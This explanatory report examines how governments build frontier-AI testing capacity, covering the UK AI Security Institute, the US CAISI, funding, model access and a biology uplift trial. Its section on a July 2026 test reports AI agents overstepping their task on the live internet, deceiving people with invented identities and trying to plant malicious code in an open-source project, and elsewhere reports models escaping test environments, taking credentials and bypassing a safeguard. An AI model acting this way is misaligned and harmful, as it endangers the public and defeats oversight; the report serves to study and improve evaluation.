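# How governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI: national laboratories, universities and contractors

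## What a government needs in order to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build frontier models run evaluations, but since 2023 several governments have wanted their own results. These governments worry mainly about help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI agents that carry out long chains of actions with little human oversight. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up a network of their testing bodies to work on common methods.

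The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, made the case for state testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An outside tester can check a company's claims without a product to protect, and a state tester can also draw on national-security information about who might misuse a model and how. The institute added that the science is too young for any test to certify a model as safe. A government that pays for testing therefore gets evidence about particular risks, but someone still has to decide what it means.

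Some of these tests take little staff time. In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a long list of questions, and a second model often marks the answers. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a job, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer. In red teaming, human experts probe the model by hand, which takes so long that they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. They are the slowest, because the testers have to recruit people and watch them work.

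### Developing, running and judging a test

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) split any audit of an AI model into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence, and judging it. For a virology exam, one person writes or picks the questions and the marking scheme, another runs the model on the exam and collects its answers, and a third person or a committee decides what the score implies, whether to order more tests, and whether the developer has to fix anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work in nearly the same way in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance NIST released in January 2026.

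Running the test is the easiest job to hand to an outsider, because parts of it are becoming routine. The governments' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has written a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose and run existing automated tests, but not how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out agent evaluations, red teaming and uplift studies, so the routine part is still fairly narrow. Stein and colleagues, using criteria they drew from nine older industries, would let private firms run standardized question sets under public oversight, and would have public bodies take a direct part in tests that need deep access to a model and touch on national security.

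A government has different reasons for keeping the other two jobs, writing the questions and judging the results. A good weapons test may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them. Judging the results means deciding how much help to a would-be attacker is tolerable, and ministers, unlike contractors, are accountable for that decision. But few civil servants can write a virology exam, so a government may well buy the questions and judge the results itself.

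Running a test and judging its result are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because the result depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing time. Whoever runs the test decides how much effort to put into this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that too little effort misses abilities the model has, while too much tuning on the test itself inflates the score. An official who receives only the final score cannot tell whether a low one reflects the model's limits or poor testing. A government that has others run its tests but judges the results itself therefore still needs a few people who could have run the tests.

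### People, access, computing power and secrets

Testing a frontier model requires staff with different skills. Machine-learning engineers can run question sets, but adversarial tests need both engineers and specialists in the danger being tested, and studies of human users need social scientists. Even automated tests need subject experts. At the AI Security Institute, these experts write the marking schemes, and staff calibrate the automatic marker against scores from human experts. Stein and colleagues assumed that some tests would take up to a dozen people for a single threat, and that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff. They called these figures first approximations, and the second was scaled to the size of the AI industry in 2024, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

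Access to the model depends on the developer. The institute's staff want both the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the released model refuse dangerous requests. Without the helpful-only version, testers may measure the model's tendency to refuse instead of the abilities that a determined attacker could use after getting past the safeguards. Staff also want to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on chosen tasks, and talk to the engineers who know it best. Much of this requires pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release.

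Developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse some of these requests, and testers have secrets too. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), a privacy problem arises when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The information evaluators need but owners want to withhold typically includes the model without its safeguards, its internal workings and its training data. It may also include the exact version under test, since an owner could in principle submit one version and sell another.

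When testers reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can in principle record every test question. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why the organizers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully secret one. UK AISI's staff ask developers to guarantee that they will not log test questions. NIST has gone further and started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them until the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

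The cost of computing power is harder to estimate because the public guidance gives no figures. Asking more questions and repeating runs more often makes results statistically more reliable but costs more. The International Network's guide leaves open whether a smaller version of a test counts as good practice. Better access can save some of the expense. If a developer reveals the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, testers don't have to ask the same question repeatedly to find an average.

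Testers need secure premises to keep information from leaking and to keep the model from escaping. UK AISI staff work in groups with separate access according to role, use code names for each company and each exercise, and have their own systems attacked regularly to find weaknesses. A tester who gives a capable model real hacking tools has to build a secure environment to contain it, as well as the test itself. PYMNTS, a trade news site, linked new scrutiny of testing environments to reports in 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped one and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

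Classified knowledge is the one input that companies cannot buy. To judge whether a model brings someone closer to a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and which groups are trying to get such a weapon. Governments keep much of this secret, and for nuclear weapons the law limits who may know it. Without this knowledge, even a careful test can measure the wrong step.

A government also needs time to test a model. The AI Security Institute said it was working towards three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard round with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and a deep round with full red teaming takes several weeks. To meet these schedules, staff design the tests and even draft the reports before the model arrives. A government therefore pays for most of the work before it knows which model it will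 test or whether the developer will allow the test.

### What one trial took: beginners in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biology experts on written tests, but it was unclear how much of that ability carried over to laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a randomized controlled trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

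The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. They received goals, an equipped laboratory and an inventory that included items they did not need, but no instructions. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of each group that finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

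Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

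The secondary results, however, suggest some benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the two results make a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025 unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

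The trial included no experts and no models from 2026. Two in five of the participants who had AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so better-trained users might have got more help from them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment, with separate spaces for the two groups and a network that blocked AI tools for one of them. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers watched it. An independent statistician handled the random assignment. Two couriers carried the samples so that the scientists assessing them could not tell which group each sample came from.

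METR (2026), a research nonprofit that employs one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. By its figures, that cost is comparable to those of two leading written tests in biology, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Talent was scarcer than money, especially people who can organize such a trial. The trial was also slow. Four new frontier models came out while it ran, and companies typically leave days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year as a check on the quick tests. A government would need a standing team to do this, which a single purchase does not provide.

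The funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, though funders had no authority over the design.

### Who employs the testers

A government can assemble these people and premises under several legal forms.

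| Legal form | Who employs the testers | What ties them to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-service office | The government | Employment, under public rules on pay and hiring |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor, often a university or a company | An operating contract; the state owns the site |
| Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a US form | The contractor | A long-term contract, usually with one sponsoring agency, and limits on outside work |
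| University grant | The university | The terms of an award; the researchers largely choose their methods |
| Procurement contract | A company or nonprofit | A specification, a price and a delivery date |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US form | Each side employs its own | A plan for joint research; the federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment, but no money |

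In the strict sense, in-house capacity means the first row, testers whom the government employs and directs itself. In the United States the boundary is blurry, because contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A scientist at Los Alamos may spend a whole career doing secret government work at a government site without ever being a civil servant. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, counts 41 FFRDCs, 16 of them sponsored by the Energy Department. The official criteria in NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* describe their work as "integral to the mission and operation of the sponsoring agency", which suggests a closer relationship than an ordinary supplier has.

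Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) exist partly to get around federal restrictions on pay and hiring. Many of these restrictions do not apply to contractors, so FFRDCs can compete for scientists more freely than agencies can. They are also allowed to see sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary data. In exchange, they must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and may not use their privileged access to compete with private firms. Contracts run for up to five years but can be renewed, and Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Even with an FFRDC, the sponsoring agency must have enough expertise of its own to review the center's performance.

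### The questions for each case

Legal form alone does not settle whether an arrangement works, so the same questions apply to every case that follows:

- Who employs the testers, and which of the three jobs do they do?
- What access do they have to models, and what secrets may they hold, whether a developer's or the state's?
- What does the work cost, and can it finish before a model's release?
- Who pays the testers, who can end their access, and do they have a financial or career reason to prefer one result (a conflict of interest)?
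- How much do they publish?
- Has a result changed a decision, by a developer or by a government?
- If the money stops or the government changes, what remains: a trained team, a set of tests, a laboratory, or only a report?

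## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring a team inside government

The United Kingdom hired testers directly into a government department and had them run the tests themselves. The team started in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the AI Safety Institute in November of that year, when the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

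The institute hired staff faster than it gained access to developers' models. By May 2024 a committee of MPs was praising its "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News, but they called its lack of access to developers' future models a "major concern". Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although such testing was supposed to be a focus of its work. The MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, because refusal went against what companies had agreed at Bletchley.

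Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the team the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the staff were scientists who would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks he had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

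A team inside government is also exposed to changes of government. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on his first day. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

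### Staff, pay and budget

British law requires departments to fill most civil-service posts on merit after open competition, and the Civil Service Commission polices the rule. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government at lower salaries than companies pay. They cite the Commission's January 2026 account of how it supports urgent and specialist recruitment.

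Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is high for a British civil servant, but many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. They presumably came for the mission, or to work closely with models that few outsiders can test. If so, the institute's hiring depends partly on its access to new models, and losing that access could make it harder to keep staff as well as to produce results.

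The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In July 2026 it had over three times as many staff as its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and mentions a government grant of £240 million in 2025. The grant is more than three and a half times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years of spending.

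Press estimates of how the institute's funding compares with that of its US counterpart, CAISI, differ mostly because of a loan. In July 2026, Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it at about eight times. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress.

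At the exchange rate The Star used in May, about $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is roughly $89 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's ratio, and 8.9 times $10 million, which is a little above the Associated Press's. The Associated Press's ratio implies a British budget nearer $80 million, so its reporter may have rounded or used an older figure. Both ratios could be roughly right even if neither country changed its spending between July and November.

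The eight-week biology trial that METR priced at $1.9 million would cost about 2% of one year of this budget. The institute could afford several such trials a year if it could find people to run them.

### Intelligence links, computing and outside help

A civil-service team can work with the intelligence agencies more easily than most contractors can. In September 2025 the institute appointed as interim director Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and businesses on cyber defence. Narayan, then a junior minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the institute works with the national security community and government experts (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

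The drawback is that outsiders can check only part of the institute's work. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers. This access helps with the institute's own research and with testing models that anyone can download and run. It matters less for closed models such as Claude or GPT, which normally run on computers that the developer controls or rents. To test those, the institute mainly needs the developer's permission and its own isolated machines where an agent can carry out its task.

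The institute has also relied on outside specialists. In September 2023, when the taskforce had few researchers and was still recruiting, it announced partnerships with Trail of Bits, a security company, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. These gave it skills in cyber security and agent testing. Outsiders remain useful to a full team for work it cannot credibly do alone, such as reviewing its own mistakes. The institute turned to METR for such a review after the July 2026 test described below.

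The institute wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. Inspect would remain available if a future government closed the institute, but the private tests and the team's experience might be lost.

### What the cyber tests measure

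The institute's published numbers are easiest to compare in cyber security, because it gives several models the same tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They test skills such as cryptography, finding flaws in software, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

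No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the institute's results from April 2026. It gives Mythos Preview a 73% success rate on these tasks, about four points above the later figure. That difference is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two models means little. The rise from zero in a year is much harder to attribute to this kind of variation.

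The institute uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which passing a narrow task doesn't show. The ranges are simulated networks where an agent has to link many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete it.

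Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May 2026 a later saved version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. It also became the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April Mythos Preview had got stuck on that range before reaching the industrial equipment.

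Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the April and May versions were equally able, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). The doubling from April to May is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the first completion of Cooling Tower is further evidence. The test does show that some models can finish the whole attack without a person guiding them, because one success is enough to establish it.

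The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no live defenders and no software watching for intruders. An agent could act conspicuously without being stopped, whereas a well-run company might have detected and removed it within the first few steps. The results are therefore most relevant to poorly defended organisations.

### The July 2026 test on the live internet

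By July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its public account of the incident that followed, the agents worked on virtual machines that were separated from the institute's other systems.

Staff had deliberately left the agents connected to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have that connection and because the agents needed to download tools. They had also switched off the developers' filters for cyber requests. Both choices were common practice in frontier testing and helped elicit the agents' full capabilities.

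Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left behind.

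In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm, though staff concede that several cases came close to causing it. The agents were stopped mostly by human caution, which a more capable agent might have overcome.

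AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the intended route look impossible. Staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because they did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. The faulty instructions do not explain every case, since some agents behaved this way even when they had all the information they needed. Staff also cannot say to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of a fictional exercise. Willison, a software developer who quoted the technical report on his blog, pointed out the same uncertainty.

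The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is true only of the response after the alarm. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

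The institute uses code names and separate access for different teams to protect secrets, but the July test needed safeguards to protect the public from the test itself. The agents used a connection that staff had left open on purpose. None of them broke out of its virtual machine or attacked the institute's own systems.

The danger in such tests comes from giving a capable agent a hard task and an open connection, so governments would not avoid it by leaving the tests to contractors. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from testing environments run by third parties and broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had also got out of a test that the company ran itself.

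A government that runs its own test on the live internet is responsible, as the operator, if the agent attacks a citizen or a foreign company. It also has no client overseeing its work. A department that buys tests can demand a safety plan and inspect the supplier's work, whereas the institute set its own rules for this test and then led the investigation into it. The institute says it intends to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two were still settling the scope at the time of its report.

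The in-house team also had advantages. It controlled the machines, could stop everything at once, and held the records of all 122 runs. It published its account about a week after the alarm. Since then it has been adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### GPT-6 Astra: the same danger in a simulation

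OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, at this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Cabinet Office confirmed, in a statement included in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, that the institute had tested Astra before its public release.

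In the institute's test, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people then install. The targets were simulated open-source maintainers, though an agent had attempted such an attack on a real project in July, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by Socket, a company that sells software security.

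Alongside the institute's simulation, Socket describes another with more reassuring results. Across 54,218 tasks, it produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged actions included taking a credential to read private messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard.

The two results are compatible, because Astra may stay within its instructions more often than Sol in ordinary work and still overstep them when a hard cyber task gives it a reason to. A developer that looked only at the broad average could miss this, which is a good argument for having a second tester choose its own scenarios. But the institute's result comes from an artificial setting and is weak evidence of how often the public version would overstep its instructions. Six days after release, OpenAI added a similar caution about its own alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),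 warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Access without a legal right

The institute has no power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and these worked well for some time. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

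In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the institute was not one of them. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

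Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US administration had asked for this. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language Minval Politika article relaying Financial Times reporting, adds that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to new models.

Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get the two companies' next models either. The White House had reportedly asked them to hold new models back from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so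 it was unclear whether the institute also had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. He also acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but that would help the institute much less with a model that a company keeps in the United States or offers only to American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Even with good access, the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, according to The Star, so they mostly have to judge a model by its behaviour.

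Dependence on the companies' goodwill could also compromise the institute's independence. Testers have reason to be lenient because the institute needs the companies to invite it back, and because some of its staff came from those companies and could return for far more money. The published findings suggest that testers have not been especially lenient. The July report was awkward for OpenAI and worse for Anthropic, and the Astra results were also awkward for OpenAI. But so much of the work is private that outsiders cannot tell whether the published findings are typical.

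Turnover among the institute's leaders is a more immediate worry. Jade Leung, who helped to found the institute, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains at the institute as vice-chair and will also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. By late November the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

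### Who acts on the results

Developers have used the institute's findings. Its pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its former department's annual accounts. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This is reasonable evidence that the institute finds vulnerabilities developers consider worth reporting, but it does not show that a developer has ever cancelled a release because of the institute.

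The institute relies on companies' promises to act on its warnings. In October 2026 MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if the institute or an intelligence agency warned them about a model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's representative said the company would investigate at once and could halt training or deployment. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. The companies would decide for themselves what counts as convincing, and both said they cannot always switch off a model running on another firm's computers.

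The institute's advice now reaches the prime minister. In November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing that they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter clearly shaped what he said in public, but it is harder to establish whether it changed a policy, because he had also been speaking to the heads of AI companies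 that week.

Earlier that month MPs had proposed giving the findings legal force. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory power to access models. The committee wants a new law and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release.

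Keeping the regulator separate helps the institute's testers get companies to cooperate. Companies share unreleased models and talk to the institute's engineers partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and they might be more guarded with a body that could block a product. Separation would only partly preserve this openness, since a regulator could still act on the institute's evidence.

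## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a small office with access to the leading developers

The United States also hired its own testers and placed them in NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Their office, CAISI, has agreements to test models from five leading American developers. It runs on about $10 million a year, and no law requires the government to keep the office.

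The office began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Congress has never authorized it, so each new administration can rename it, change its work or close it.

The staff had reason to worry about this in early 2025. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired employees still on probation, who are easier to dismiss. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation because the office was so new, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in favour of keeping the institute. The personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. But in February, Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute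 nor NIST had a permanent head.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI that June. Officials described the change as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give the center a legal basis, said in January 2026 that it had kept many of the same functions.

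In autumn 2026, CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### How the agreements supply models

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, under Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director. They let the institute test the companies' models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. In May 2026 the center also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

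The terms can change with the government. NIST and the developers renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which can then decide whether to change the product.

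By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small office, but NIST did not say how many took place before release or how thorough they were. At $10 million a year, the center had received roughly $20 million since the first agreements. Even if it had spent all of that on testing, it would have spent an average of about $500,000 per evaluation. METR priced the biology trial at $1.9 million, nearly four times as much, so few of the 40 can have included a study on that scale.

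### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A single trial like the one in biology would use 19% of that annual funding. The federal technology loan helps somewhat but covers only two years.

Testing is only part of CAISI's work. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It was also helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to evaluate AI systems. Another project concerns standards for AI agents.

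Pay makes it hard to expand the team. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted an organization that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government.

CAISI has nevertheless recruited some strong researchers. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Temporary postings could bring in more people with recent experience of frontier models. But they would take their knowledge of the government's tests with them when they left, and some would expect to return to companies whose models they had tested.

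### H.R. 9363 and the money it leaves out

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, published a draft of a much larger AI bill in June 2026. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

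The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The lower figure comes from a House rule that, according to Transformer, stops introduced bills from giving agencies more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Obernolte told the July hearing that the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

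Accounts of his attempt to raise the figure differ. FedScoop reports that he offered a $100 million amendment in committee and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's two sources said the procedural rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The parties probably did not disagree about the amount, since Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

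At $20 million, CAISI's budget would be less than a quarter of the British institute's, and at $100 million it would be slightly larger than the British institute's. Even $20 million would not be certain, because an authorization only sets out what Congress may spend, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

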